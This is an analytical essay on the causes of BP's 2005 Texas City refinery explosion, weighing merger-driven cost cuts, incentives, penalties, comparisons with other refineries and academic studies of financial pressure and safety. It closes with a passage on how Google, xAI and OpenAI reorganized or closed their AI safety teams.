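The first argument depends heavily on the term "critical factor", which Mogford's team used for failures at or near the unit. A budget decision made in London six years earlier was therefore unlikely to qualify. The second argument is stronger, but much of the extra money went to breakdowns and environmental projects. Merritt, the CSB's chairman, told Congress that BP's own 2003 safety audit had found a "checkbook mentality" at Texas City, meaning that budgets were too small to deal with the risks the refinery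 had already identified.

BP could also point to the wording of the 1999 order, which, according to the Baker Panel, required refineries to cut their budgets by 25 percent "without jeopardizing the integrity of the facility". This suggests that executives did not want unsafe cuts. However, at least one senior manager told the panel that progress toward this target became a milestone in every plant manager's performance contract. BP therefore rewarded managers for making the cut, but nobody formally checked whether Texas City could make it safely.

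When the CSB published its final report in March 2007, BP expressed "strong disagreement" with many of the findings (Dittrick, 2007, *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*). BP did not say which ones, so there was little to test. Merritt overstated the case against BP when she called the explosion "the inevitable result of a series of actions" by the company's executives and board. In its report, the CSB said only that reviews of organizational changes would have made the disaster less likely. The evidence supports this weaker claim, since the unit had been started up 18 times in the previous five years without such a disaster, under much the same budgets and managers.

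Browne accepted part of the criticism. At staff meetings in October 2006, he said that BP had developed a "make do" mentality when money was short in refining, and that a business which goes without something for long enough stops noticing the risk. The Baker Panel generally agreed, but observed that his explanation seemed to attribute the problem to refining managers who had not seen the need to spend more. That is inconsistent with the manager's refusal to make the full cut in 1999 and with the request from Texas City in 2004.

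On 4 April 2008, Browne gave a deposition, which the Texas Supreme Court had limited to an hour by telephone. According to the Southeast Texas Record's *BP's Browne gives deposition regarding explosion*, Coon said Browne had testified that he did not know budget cuts were damaging the refinery. Browne did know that cost pressure was leading companies in the industry to put off routine maintenance. According to the legal news site LawFuel, he also said he had not read the CSB's report, which colleagues had described to him in a meeting.

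Coon admitted that the deposition contained no "smoking gun", but argued that it showed a chief executive preoccupied with BP's next acquisition rather than the safety of what it had already bought. *All show, no go*, an editorial in the Southeast Texas Record, replied that the head of such a large company should focus on growth and competition, not on managing distant engineers.

The editorial is right that nobody could expect Browne to know about a faulty level transmitter. But he had set the 25 percent target himself, and the CSB's complaint was that executives cut spending without finding out how it would affect safety. If Browne did not know the cuts' effect, that does little to answer the complaint, though it is a good defense against the charge that he knowingly endangered people.

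Browne's memoir, *Beyond Business*, adds little about the cause. He wrote that he wished someone had told him to ask "more disagreeable questions". People sometimes quote this in connection with Texas City, but Rowell (2010), in *Lord Browne Reveals All*, presents it as regret about BP's oil spill in Alaska.

Another argument is that BP brought a harsher attitude to a gentler company. PBS (2010) reported that BP had put a value of $10 million on a human life for cost-benefit calculations, which Amoco had generally been unwilling to do. In a 1999 email, a BP risk manager called this difference "more a cultural issue than a technical one". Regulators also put a value on life, and a high value can justify spending more on safety. At $10 million each, the explosion's 15 deaths come to $150 million before any damage to the refinery. Amoco had also made most of the cuts to the refinery's budget,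 which weakens the contrast between the two companies.

### Hopkins on structure and incentives

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, tried to explain why managers who did not want an explosion kept making decisions that made one more likely. In *Failure to Learn* (2008), his book about Texas City, he put much of the blame on BP's decentralized structure. The business unit leaders had to deliver profits and also decide how much to spend on safety, while the specialists at headquarters were too few and had too little authority to overrule them.

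Hopkins thought bonuses made this worse. They rewarded managers for financial results and, to a lesser extent, for low injury rates. A manager could do well on both while the risk of an explosion grew. Most managers will never have a major accident, so a bonus for avoiding one has little effect. He therefore wanted companies to measure and reward the condition of their safeguards, such as whether alarms worked and inspections were on time.

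Hopkins was wary of treating "culture" as a final explanation. If workers at Texas City ignored alarms and managers accepted cuts without complaint, he thought one still had to explain why this seemed sensible to them. He looked for the answer in how BP organized and paid its people, which executives can change more directly than attitudes. The CSB and the Baker Panel also discussed structure and incentives, but they emphasized safety culture more.

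His argument about attention to rare disasters is the least disputed. Chappell said that BP had reduced injury rates at Texas City by 70 percent, and that this led the company to believe conditions were improving. The CSB and the Baker Panel said much the same. The 25 percent milestone in managers' contracts supports the argument about incentives, although it does not show that any manager cut a particular safeguard to earn a bonus.

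The argument about decentralization needs more qualification, since Amoco's central safety group had not kept the refinery safe either. Explanations that rely on money alone also have a weakness, because spending more does little for safety if managers spend it badly. The Baker Panel noted that the refineries with the most reliable equipment often don't spend the most on maintenance.

Hopkins's explanation and the cost explanation account for different failures. A shortage of money helps explain the lost training and the merged board operator posts. Weak authority over process safety and inattention to rare disasters explain the abandoned alarm checks and the unreviewed trailers much better. The merger made both problems worse, through the 1999 cut and the loss of Amoco's central safety group.

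### What the penalties established

In September 2005 OSHA found more than 300 willful violations at Texas City and fined BP over $21 million, then the largest fine in OSHA's history. A violation is willful if the employer knowingly disregarded a legal requirement or a hazard, or was plainly indifferent to it. BP settled by agreeing to pay the fine, correct every violation and hire an outside expert to audit the whole refinery.

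OSHA had been much less severe before. Its records show 10 deaths at the site over the previous 20 years, and in that time it proposed penalties of $270,255 and collected $77,860, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB). It had carried out only one planned process safety inspection there, in 1998. When the CSB criticized OSHA's enforcement, the head of OSHA said the CSB's report confirmed his agency's finding that BP "did not make safety and health a priority". EHS Today's *BP, OSHA Respond to Texas City Report* (2007) noted that he did not address whether OSHA shared any of the blame.

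In October 2007 BP Products North America agreed to plead guilty to a felony under the federal Clean Air Act, which also covers accidental chemical releases. It admitted that it had lacked proper written procedures for maintaining equipment and had not warned contractors in the trailers about the danger. The deal included a $50 million fine and three years' probation. Victims objected, and in July 2008 they said in a report that the refinery still had the same widespread violations, according to Claims Journal's *Texas Refinery Violations Could Lead to Another Major Accident* (2008). A federal judge accepted the plea in March 2009.

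OSHA's next inspection gave the victims some support. In October 2009 the agency proposed another $87.4 million in penalties, most of it because BP had not corrected hazards as it had promised in the 2005 settlement. In 2010 BP agreed to pay $50.6 million for those failures, and in 2012 it settled most of the remaining citations for $13 million.

The penalties are stronger evidence that BP broke the law than of what caused the explosion. OSHA did not have to show that a violation contributed to the accident, and many of the more than 300 violations across the refinery probably did not. The guilty plea is more relevant because the physical evidence shows both the poor maintenance and the occupied trailers. Kaszniak thought the accident probably would not have happened if the refinery had thoroughly followed OSHA's process safety rule. But prosecutors never had to prove at trial how the maintenance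 failures arose or whether budget cuts contributed to them.

The civil cases did not establish the cause either. By January 2007 BP had settled hundreds of lawsuits and set aside $1.6 billion for legal disputes, according to Fox News' *Report Cites Unsafe Conditions at BP Refineries Before Deadly Texas City Explosion*. Settlements pay victims without a jury deciding what caused their injuries. The lawsuits were more useful for the evidence they produced, namely the Bonse report and Browne's testimony.

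OSHA could not penalize BP for failing to review the decisions most closely connected with the merger, such as the 25 percent cut, because its rule did not cover them.

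## What comparisons with other refineries and other firms show

Other refineries and companies give some idea of what would have happened at Texas City without the merger. If the merger was the main cause of Texas City's problems, the refineries BP acquired should have been in worse condition than the one it already owned. Companies should also have more accidents after a takeover, or when money is short, than similar companies without those pressures.

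### BP's five American refineries

The closest comparison is with BP's other four American refineries, because the Baker Panel studied all five in 2006. In its survey, employees and contractors read 65 statements about process safety at their refinery and chose one of five answers, from "agree" to "disagree". Texas City supplied almost half of the responses, so the results for each site are more useful than the overall figures.

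The last three columns of the table show how many people gave the safer answer to three of the statements. They cover only employees whose jobs brought them close to process hazards, such as operators, maintenance workers and engineers.

| Refinery | Owner before BP | Plant managers since 1997 | Response rate | The refinery encourages people to raise concerns | Workers report minor incidents | Short-term finances do not compromise process safety |
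|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry Point | ARCO | 2 | 74% | 95% | 77% | 83% |
| Carson | ARCO | 4 | 67% | 86% | 54% | 80% |
| Whiting | Amoco | 5 | 65% | 87% | 62% | 69% |
| Texas City | Amoco | 9 | 76% | 72% | 47% | 56% |
| Toledo | Standard Oil of Ohio, until 1987 | 5 | 71% | 67% | 56% | 54% |

The refineries that BP had recently acquired were not worse as a group. Toledo, which BP had owned since 1987, had the lowest score on two of the three statements. Across the whole survey, Texas City scored below the five-refinery average on 62 of the 65 statements and Toledo on 56. The panel's interviews similarly suggested a very strong safety culture at Cherry Point, a generally positive one at Carson, a mixed but improving one at Whiting and a weak one at Toledo. Texas City's had long been very poor but seemed to be improving.

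Toledo's problems had little to do with Amoco. In the 1990s, under BP, the refinery cut its own maintenance department and gave most of the work to contractors, which employees still resented. They also knew that BP had considered selling the refinery between 2000 and 2004. Fifty-four percent of operators disagreed that management's actions put a high priority on process safety, compared with 12 percent of operations managers. About half of the operators thought they could not challenge management's decisions on process safety without facing negative consequences.

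So BP could run a refinery badly without having just acquired it, which counts against the merger being the main cause. But Toledo is only one small refinery, and its score could also be explained by how long it had been under BP. By 2006 that was 19 years, compared with about seven for Amoco's refineries and about six for ARCO's. If BP's management slowly damaged the refineries it owned, Toledo should be the worst, and the merger would matter because it put Texas City under that management.

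This explanation does not work well for the other four. BP had owned Texas City for little more than a year longer than Cherry Point, yet Texas City scored 23 to 30 points lower on the three statements. The Baker Panel also thought that the good safety cultures at ARCO's former refineries and the serious problems at Texas City predated BP's ownership. BP therefore probably inherited much of the difference between the refineries.

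Whiting is the best comparison for Texas City because it had the same former owner and joined BP on the same day. Both refineries lost Amoco's central process safety group, and the 25 percent order of 1999 applied to both. Whiting still scored 13 to 15 points higher than Texas City. Some Whiting employees thought BP had reduced funding after the merger, but most thought BP had improved safety compared with Amoco.

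The merger alone therefore cannot explain why Texas City was worse than Whiting. Some of the gap may come from the South Houston reorganization and the rapid turnover of managers, which affected Whiting less. Labor relations at Texas City were also bad long before BP arrived. Operators there were still complaining in 2006 that Amoco had abolished the post of chief operator in 1985.

The merger could still have made both refineries less safe than they would have been if Amoco had stayed independent. The same budget cut can also do more damage at a refinery already in poor condition, and a comparison of two refineries cannot separate that effect from the effects of local management.

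Refineries with worse survey results generally went through more plant managers. This fits the argument that turnover weakens safety, but five refineries are too few to establish it. Refineries may also replace managers more often because they are failing.

### How one refinery improved

Carson shows that a refinery's safety culture can change quickly. Many employees said it had a poor safety culture and a worsening record for most of the 1990s, when ARCO owned it. After three significant process safety incidents in 1998, the plant manager, Mike Hoffman, made it clear that he would tolerate no more, told staff they could all report concerns without fear, and got money from ARCO to fix the problems. Employees said the culture was already good when BP took over in 2000.

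Hoffman later took charge of BP's refining, and the Bonse report placed him in its top tier. His attitude to safety probably didn't differ that much between the two jobs. At Carson he ran one refinery and had an owner willing to pay for repairs, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

The ARCO refineries had other advantages. Cherry Point, which ARCO built in 1971, was newer and simpler than Texas City, and most of its workforce lived in the same small community. Its safety committee of 60 volunteers met for a full day every month and had a budget of $750,000 a year. Carson was in one of the most heavily regulated parts of the country, and staff said inspectors from one agency or another might turn up almost daily. Many of the staff thought this made the refinery safer, and the panel did not disagree. Any of these advantages could produce good survey results under almost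 any owner.

### What the technical reviews found

A survey measures what people believe, so the panel also sent technical consultants to look at equipment and records. Teams of five or six spent two weeks at each refinery except Texas City. They checked samples and did not try to find every fault.

The Baker Panel reported overdue inspections at all five refineries, including those with good survey results. BP's figures for Cherry Point showed no overdue inspections from 2000 to 2004, but in 2002 BP's own auditors had found 89 relief valves, 37 tanks and 81 pressure vessels there past their inspection dates. The two sets of figures may describe different times of year, but the panel doubted the reported zeros, and its consultants found more overdue inspections in 2006. The panel also thought Cherry Point was overconfident and sometimes hostile to oversight from headquarters.

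The most urgent hazard was at Whiting, where seven of the eight relief valves on one tower had pressure trapped between the valve and the rupture disk beneath it. The disk is a thin plate meant to burst when the pressure in the tower gets too high. Trapped pressure pushes back on the disk, so it may burst too late. Operators had logged the readings every quarter for two years. BP fixed the problem quickly once the consultants pointed it out.

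Leaks are a better measure of process safety than injuries, because an explosion or fire usually starts with something escaping from a pipe or vessel. Texas City reported 399 leaks in 2002, 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004. Toledo reported 99 in 2005 and Carson 17, the next highest of the other refineries. Dividing by capacity allows a rough comparison:

| Refinery | Year | Leaks | Leaks per 100,000 barrels of daily capacity |
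|---|---|---|---|
| Texas City | 2004 | 607 | 129 |
| Toledo | 2005 | 99 | 66 |
| Carson | 2005 | 17 | 6 |

Texas City also had chemical units, which makes its rate look higher, and the refineries may have counted leaks differently, as they did overdue inspections. But the difference is very large, and differences in reporting probably do not explain it, because employees at the two weak refineries were about as likely as Carson's, or less likely, to say that colleagues reported minor incidents. The leak figures therefore support the survey's ranking of Texas City and Toledo well below Carson.

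The reviews also suggest how the acquisitions contributed. More than five years after BP bought them, the four refineries still relied heavily on their former owners' systems, standards and procedures, some of which were badly out of date. BP had disbanded the central groups that used to support those systems. This probably did less harm at Cherry Point and Carson because ARCO had left them in better condition.

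The panel could not compare BP with other oil companies, but Rodríguez, Payne and colleagues (2011), in *The impact of the BP baker report*, asked process safety specialists how far the panel's findings applied elsewhere. Of the 331 who had read at least part of the report, 63 percent thought that at least three quarters of the findings applied to other plants, and only eight people thought the findings were unique to BP. The researchers invited 5,106 subscribers to a mailing list and got 384 replies, so the respondents probably had a particular interest in the subject. The survey recorded opinions and did not measure conditions at other plants, but it gives a reason to doubt that all of BP's problems were peculiar to BP.

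### Grangemouth

BP also had serious trouble at Grangemouth, a refinery and petrochemical complex in Scotland that never belonged to Amoco. Between 29 May and 10 June 2000, the complex had a power failure, a burst steam main and a large fire. Human Factors 101's *BP Grangemouth*, a web page on the incidents, describes it as one of the largest of about 950 major hazard sites in Britain, with around 2,000 employees. A senior official at HSE, the British safety regulator, thought that only luck had prevented casualties.

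The fire started in a unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products. According to a summary by IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, staff had not investigated earlier vibration problems with the unit's equipment or passed on what they knew. Similarly, Texas City's managers later failed to investigate previous startups in which crews had overfilled the tower.

HSE's *Major Incident Investigation Report* (2003) concluded that BP's managers, at the site and in the wider group, "did not detect and intervene early enough on deteriorating performance". The managers had judged the danger of a major accident partly by how often injuries kept workers off work. BP acknowledged that an improving injury rate could give a false sense of security. Inquiries into the incidents also found that cost targets and decentralized management had contributed to them.

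Grangemouth therefore shows that BP had these weaknesses at one of its own sites and did not simply inherit them from Amoco. The weaknesses could arise without a merger, but the merger exposed Texas City to a way of managing that had also failed in Scotland.

Grangemouth is hard to use as an example of BP without the merger, because the incidents there happened 17 months after the deal closed and ten months after Browne had doubled the savings target for the whole company. Some of the pressure on costs at Grangemouth may therefore have come from the merger too. The site was also going through its own reorganization at the time, combining the management systems of BP's oil and chemicals businesses.

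The stronger criticism of BP is that its managers knew nearly five years before the explosion that injury rates could hide a growing risk of a major accident, but kept relying on them at their American refineries.

### The merger in Norway

In Norway, a regulator examined the merger while it was happening. Amoco ran the Valhall and Hod oil fields in the North Sea, and BP ran Ula and Gyda. Industriminne Valhall's *Unification and the unions*, part of a history of the Valhall field, describes how the companies combined their Norwegian businesses under a 90-day plan with 41 required activities.

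The combined company cut its onshore staff by 53 percent, leaving four fields with fewer people on land than two had needed before. In December 1998 the unions wrote to the prime minister and to the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, which regulated offshore safety, to warn that the cuts would raise the risk of accidents. The company had promised to protect offshore jobs during the 90 days. It also argued that Valhall needed no more onshore support than the former BP team gave to Ula and Gyda.

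The directorate sided with the unions. It maintained that cuts onshore would inevitably affect offshore workers, who depended on engineers and other specialists on land. Telling offshore workers that their jobs were safe had also discouraged them from getting involved in the planning. The onshore departments did not have enough people to both manage their own reorganization and support the changes offshore. On 2 November 1999, the directorate issued a report on how BP Amoco had planned and carried out the restructuring, and gave the company notice of an order.

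This is some of the most direct evidence about the merger, because it concerns the reorganization itself and dates from the same year. It also makes it less likely that only Texas City's managers cut staff without properly working out the consequences. But it covers how BP Amoco planned the cuts, not accidents, so it cannot show how much the risk rose. Industriminne Valhall also relies heavily on union documents and interviews with union officials, who had an interest in stressing the danger.

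The Norwegian directorate could question a company about a reorganization before anything had gone wrong, whereas BP did not have to justify the 1999 cuts at Texas City to OSHA.

### Financial pressure and injuries

Studies of many companies can test whether financial pressure generally makes work more dangerous. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) combined US government injury records with company accounts for 2002 to 2009. Its main sample had 43,721 yearly records from 25,380 workplaces belonging to 2,251 companies. Cohn and Wardlaw suspected that safety spending is easy to cut because its benefits come slowly and are hard to measure.

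The researchers first looked at debt, since a company that owes a lot has less money to spare and may find it harder to borrow more. They compared each workplace with itself in different years, and allowed for changes that affected its whole industry or state. Comparing indebted companies with others would be misleading. For example, factories with heavy machinery are dangerous, and their owners can borrow a lot because the machinery makes good collateral.

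An increase in debt of one standard deviation, or about 22 percent of a company's assets, was followed by 5.6 percent more injuries the next year. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work rose by 6.5 percent. The average workplace had about 41 injuries per 1,000 workers a year, so a 5.6 percent increase is roughly two more. Injuries did not predict later debt, which makes it less likely that the cost of injuries caused the borrowing.

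The evidence on cash was weaker. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but the relationship disappeared once the researchers compared workplaces with themselves. They therefore looked for events that had suddenly given some companies more money, or less, for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004, Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a much lower tax rate, which gave some of them a windfall.
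- When credit dried up in 2007 and 2008, companies with a lot of debt falling due had trouble replacing it.
- Changes in the oil price gave oil producers more or less money to spend on their other businesses.

In the first two cases, the researchers matched workplaces affected by the event with similar unaffected ones and compared how their injury rates changed. They used much the same method for oil prices, although these moved throughout the period. The results were broadly consistent, with fewer injuries when companies had more money, especially at companies with more debt. Cohn and Wardlaw estimated that a typical increase in cash flow (one standard deviation) would lower the injury rate by about 8 to 12 percent. They acknowledged that other differences between the companies could have affected the results, but thought these were unlikely to skew three unrelated tests in the same direction.

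The oil price test is particularly relevant to BP because oil was very cheap in 1998. It suggests that a fall in the oil price can make an oil company's other plants more dangerous even without a merger. An independent Amoco might also have cut safety spending at Texas City in 1999. However, the test covered only 150 workplaces belonging to 19 oil producers, so its result is the least certain of the three.

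BP also differed from most companies short of money because it could have afforded to spend more on Texas City, its most profitable refinery in 2004. Its executives chose to set tight budgets, partly because they had promised investors savings. The effect on the refinery may have been much the same as that of a real shortage, because a plant manager cannot spend money that headquarters will not release. But the study does not measure this kind of pressure directly.

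In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) compared companies that had just met or narrowly beaten analysts' profit forecasts with companies that had missed them or beaten them easily. Managers who narrowly reach a target have often cut costs at the last minute to do so. The companies that just met or narrowly beat forecasts had higher injury rates, heavier workloads and less spending of the kind managers can easily postpone. The parallel with BP is not exact, because its savings targets ran for years rather than a single reporting period, but its managers faced a similar temptation to cut spending to meet a target.

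Lenders can create the same pressure. A loan usually comes with conditions, and a company that breaks one gives its lenders much more influence over its spending. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that safety got worse for ordinary employees after lenders gained this influence, and attributes the change to pressure to cut costs.

Filer and Golbe (2003), however, found that companies with more debt had fewer violations of OSHA's safety rules. One possible reason is that debt forces managers to run a company carefully, which may also make it safer. Cohn and Wardlaw replied that the earlier study used a small sample and did not compare each workplace with itself over time. They also noted that a company can cut safety spending in ways that injure people without breaking a rule. These are good reasons to prefer Cohn and Wardlaw's larger study, but debt is not harmful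 in every case.

### What injury counts leave out

Most of these studies count injuries, the measure that misled BP. The most common causes of workplace injuries in the United States are contact with objects, falls and overexertion. A lack of money could increase both these injuries and the risk of an explosion, because preventing either depends on training, supervision and maintenance. But a company can also reduce falls and vehicle accidents fairly cheaply while putting off pipe inspections.

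BP's own figures show that the recordable injury rate in its refining and marketing division fell by 12 percent between 2002 and 2003, while the number of leaks at Texas City rose by 24 percent. A researcher using only injury data would have counted BP's refining business as a success.

In the survey by Rodríguez and colleagues, 77 percent of the specialists who had read the Baker Panel's report still thought process safety and personal safety were positively related, and 12 percent thought they were unrelated. A positive relationship may hold at most companies but not at a particular refinery.

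Studies of airlines and mines are more relevant to a refinery explosion because they cover serious accidents and deaths. Cohn and Wardlaw cite two studies, from 1990 and 1997, in which airlines with lower operating margins were more likely to have serious accidents. The 1997 study also found some evidence that debt mattered, but only for airlines whose debts exceeded their assets. Nie and Zhao (2015) found more deaths at Chinese coal mining companies with more debt. These results suggest that financial pressure affects more than minor injuries, although each study covers one industry with its own hazards.

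### What happens when the owner changes

A merger brings in new owners as well as new budgets, and studies of ownership give a more favorable picture. In *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2017) found that injury rates fell by more than a tenth after private equity firms bought companies listed on the stock market. These firms are investors that buy whole businesses and usually sell them after some years, and many people would expect them to cut safety spending.

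The researchers thought that leaving the stock market had freed managers from the pressure to show good results every quarter, so they could concentrate on running the business well. This explanation fits the finding about profit forecasts, but it fits less easily with the finding about debt, because private equity firms usually borrow heavily to buy a company. The new owner's decisions may matter more than the company's debt.

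BP's takeover of Amoco was in some ways the reverse of these buyouts. Texas City stayed within a listed company, and its new executives had just promised investors billions of dollars in savings. Although the study is good evidence that a change of owner need not make a workplace more dangerous, it does little to show that BP's takeover was harmless.

Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) is a better comparison, because nuclear plants, like refineries, have to prevent rare disasters. As American states opened their electricity markets to competition, regulated utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety to make money. Hausman compared reactors before and after they were sold with reactors that had not changed hands. She looked at fires, workers'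 radiation exposure and unplanned events that could lead to an accident. She found no sign that safety had worsened, and some measures improved. The reactors also produced more electricity.

Her result is the strongest evidence here against the idea that new owners and a stronger profit motive generally make hazardous plants less safe. The problem with injury counts also affects it much less, since most of her measures concern the plant itself.

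Nuclear plants differ from refineries in two ways that probably helped. The federal regulator keeps its own inspectors at every plant, whereas OSHA had rarely inspected process safety at Texas City. Many of the buyers also specialized in running reactors, so a plant could gain expertise when it was sold, while Texas City lost the support of Amoco's specialists.

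## What is on record about consolidations at AI developers

Companies that develop AI have had mergers of their own. In 2023 Google combined its two main AI laboratories. This was a clear case of consolidation, in which a company puts whole research organizations under one leadership. Elon Musk's company xAI combined with the social network X in 2025 and with the rocket company SpaceX in 2026. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is a useful contrast because it closed or broke up several safety teams between 2024 and 2026 without merging with anyone. (Meta has also reorganized its AI research more than once.)

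These companies use "safety" for several kinds of work. Some teams test a new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Others research alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend. Teams with "responsible AI" in their names often work on more everyday problems, such as biased or inaccurate answers. A company can therefore enlarge one safety team while closing another.

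Much less is public about safety at these companies than about safety at BP. Most of what is public comes from notes to staff that a company chose to publish, from former employees who gave their names, or from reporters relying on unnamed sources. The notes are good evidence of who reports to whom, because thousands of employees would notice a mistake, but weaker evidence of why the company made a change. Former employees can be much franker about the reasons, but they usually left because they were unhappy. Readers cannot judge an unnamed source, so those reports are most useful when the company confirms part of the story.

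### Google

Until 2023 Google had two large groups doing advanced AI research. One was DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis and others had started in London in 2010, and the other was the Brain team, part of Google Research. On 20 April 2023 Google merged them into one laboratory, Google DeepMind, under Hassabis.

The main stated reason for merging DeepMind and Google Brain was speed. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) told employees that building more capable AI safely meant solving very hard problems, which required faster work, closer collaboration and simpler decision-making. In *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, Alba and Love (2023) called the merger Google's latest move to keep from falling behind its competitors. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than five months earlier.

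Hassabis's memo details who would run research and products. Koray Kavukcuoglu would lead research, with Zoubin Ghahramani joining the research leadership under him, and Eli Collins would become vice president of product. Kavukcuoglu would also lead a new scientific board to oversee the laboratory's progress and direction. Hassabis wrote about developing AI "safely and responsibly", but he did not mention a safety team or name anyone to lead that work. As head of the laboratory, he was ultimately responsible for that work himself. Google did not explain publicly what the merger meant for any safety team, and the omission does not show that any of them lost people or influence.

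Some of Google's safety staff stayed outside the merged laboratory, Google DeepMind, for another year. In April 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved Google Research's Responsible AI teams there, along with its remaining teams that built AI models. Google had recently moved other responsibility teams to its central Trust and Safety group.

In *Building for our AI future*, Pichai made the fullest case that combining teams would help safety. He wanted the Responsible AI teams "closer to where the models are built and scaled" and thought the moves would make it clearer who was responsible at each stage. Google was also introducing standard requirements for launching AI features and investing more in testing, including "red team" exercises, in which staff attack a system to find its weaknesses.

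Putting safety staff near the people who train the models makes sense because a problem is usually easier to fix before a model is finished. The claim about clearer responsibility is harder to assess, because safety staff now worked in at least two parts of the company and Pichai did not say who led either group or who could delay a release. He also gave no figures for staff or money, so nobody outside Google can tell how large the new investment in testing was.

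Reuters noted that Google's 2024 consolidation followed a series of job cuts, even as the company spent more on AI. The cuts were spread across the company, and Reuters did not link them to the safety teams. Google had also recently paused the image generator in Gemini, its main family of AI models, after it produced historically inaccurate pictures. That episode may have been part of the reason Google moved the teams, though Pichai did not mention it.

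The merged laboratory has almost certainly had more computing power than its predecessors. Pichai wrote that the 2024 change would concentrate the most compute-intensive work in one place. PYMNTS's *Google Consolidates AI-Building Teams Across Research and DeepMind* mentioned a report that Google's spending on AI would pass $100 billion. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reported that Google planned to spend up to $205 billion in a single year. Neither figure shows how much went to safety work.

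### Google's changes in 2026

Hassabis ran the merged laboratory for more than three years. On 5 August 2026 he handed its daily management to Kavukcuoglu and became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Kavukcuoglu now reports to Pichai and oversees Gemini model development, advanced research, and the teams responsible for the Gemini app and for outside developers. Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior AI scientists, left after 27 years to start a company with his colleague Sanjay Ghemawat. Google is a founding investor.

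Pichai and Hassabis, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, presented the change as a way to speed up the laboratory's work while giving Hassabis time to think about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Reporters, however, described a laboratory in trouble. Nolan (2026), writing in Fortune, called the change a major restructuring that formalized Hassabis's shift away from daily management. A few days later, Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026) put much more weight on delays and exhausted employees. The Straits Times reported that Google was concentrating its AI leaders in California and that some London staff were leaving.

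Google's account and the reporters' account are compatible. Pichai wrote that the laboratory needed to improve in some areas. But a company would not explain its missed deadlines in a published note to staff, so the reporters' account probably explains better why Google acted in August.

Neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned the laboratory's safety teams. Three weeks later, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving an AI responsibility team of about 90 people out of Google DeepMind. The team would join global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy, as part of a wider reorganization in early September. Some people inside Google feared that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks and cybersecurity threats in new models.

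This seems to go against Pichai's argument in 2024, when he moved responsibility teams into the laboratory to bring them closer to the models. Some of the same people may have moved both times. The latest move may have advantages, since a team outside the laboratory does not answer to the executive who has to finish the next model. But global affairs has an interest in how Google looks to governments, so the team may now face pressure from there instead.

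The transfer was also probably smaller than the headline suggests. Google DeepMind has long had technical safety researchers as well as responsibility staff, and a team of 90 is unlikely to include all of them. The evidence for the move is weaker than for Google's earlier changes, because the worries came from unnamed people and were about what might happen later.

### xAI

xAI makes the chatbot Grok. Musk announced in March 2025 that it had bought X, which he also owned, to combine the two companies' data, models, computing power and staff. On 2 February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI in turn. The announcement was a statement on SpaceX's website, signed by Musk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). Unnamed people told Bloomberg that the deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion.

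Musk said he combined the companies to put data centers in space, because AI would need more electricity and cooling than was practical on Earth. Fortune (2026) reported that he expected this to help with the huge cost of building and running AI systems. The announcement also described the combined company's mission as making a "sentient sun", which *xAI Blasts Off* interpreted as a fanciful description of highly advanced AI.

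xAI also badly needed money. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described a company with billions of dollars of debt and little revenue, much of which came from Musk's other businesses. It was spending about $1 billion a month more than it took in, according to a Bloomberg figure repeated in AI News Hub's *SpaceX Acquires Elon Musk's AI Startup xAI* (2026). SpaceX was profitable by comparison and was preparing to sell shares to the public. *xAI Blasts Off* cited a New York Times report that it hoped to raise about $50 billion. The deal therefore probably gave xAI's researchers more to spend on computing than they would have had otherwise.

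Musk was already chief executive of both SpaceX and xAI when SpaceX bought xAI (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*). The purchase did not change who was ultimately responsible for xAI's safety. It also did not combine two AI laboratories, so Musk had no competing safety teams to merge or choose between.

Safety was a pressing matter at xAI at the time because regulators were looking into the company over sexualized images that Grok had spread. The purchase is well documented as a financial transaction, but reports about its price and financing cannot show whether xAI's safety staff grew, shrank or got new managers. They therefore provide very little evidence of how a merger affects safety work.

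### OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI changed its safety organization more often than Google did. The table covers the four teams that news reports usually mention.

| Team | Its work | When OpenAI closed or split it | What happened to its leaders and staff | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on controlling AI more capable than people | May 2024 | Both leaders resigned | Named former leader |
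| AGI Readiness | Advice on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AGI | October 2024 | The leader resigned, and the staff moved to other teams | Named former leader |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting OpenAI's stated mission of benefiting humanity | Early 2026 | The leader became "chief futurist" and resigned in July, and seven employees moved | Press report |
| Preparedness | Assessing whether models could cause catastrophes | End of July 2026, though OpenAI denies closing it | The leader took a narrower job, and senior staff divided the work by subject | Unnamed sources, partly confirmed by OpenAI |

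The number of safety teams OpenAI has closed depends on what counts as a safety team. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* called Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment. In August 2026, TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* counted three closures, including Preparedness but not Mission Alignment. Leaving out Mission Alignment seems right, because the team had seven employees and existed to promote the company's mission, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Superalignment was a technical research team to which OpenAI had promised 20 percent of its computing power.

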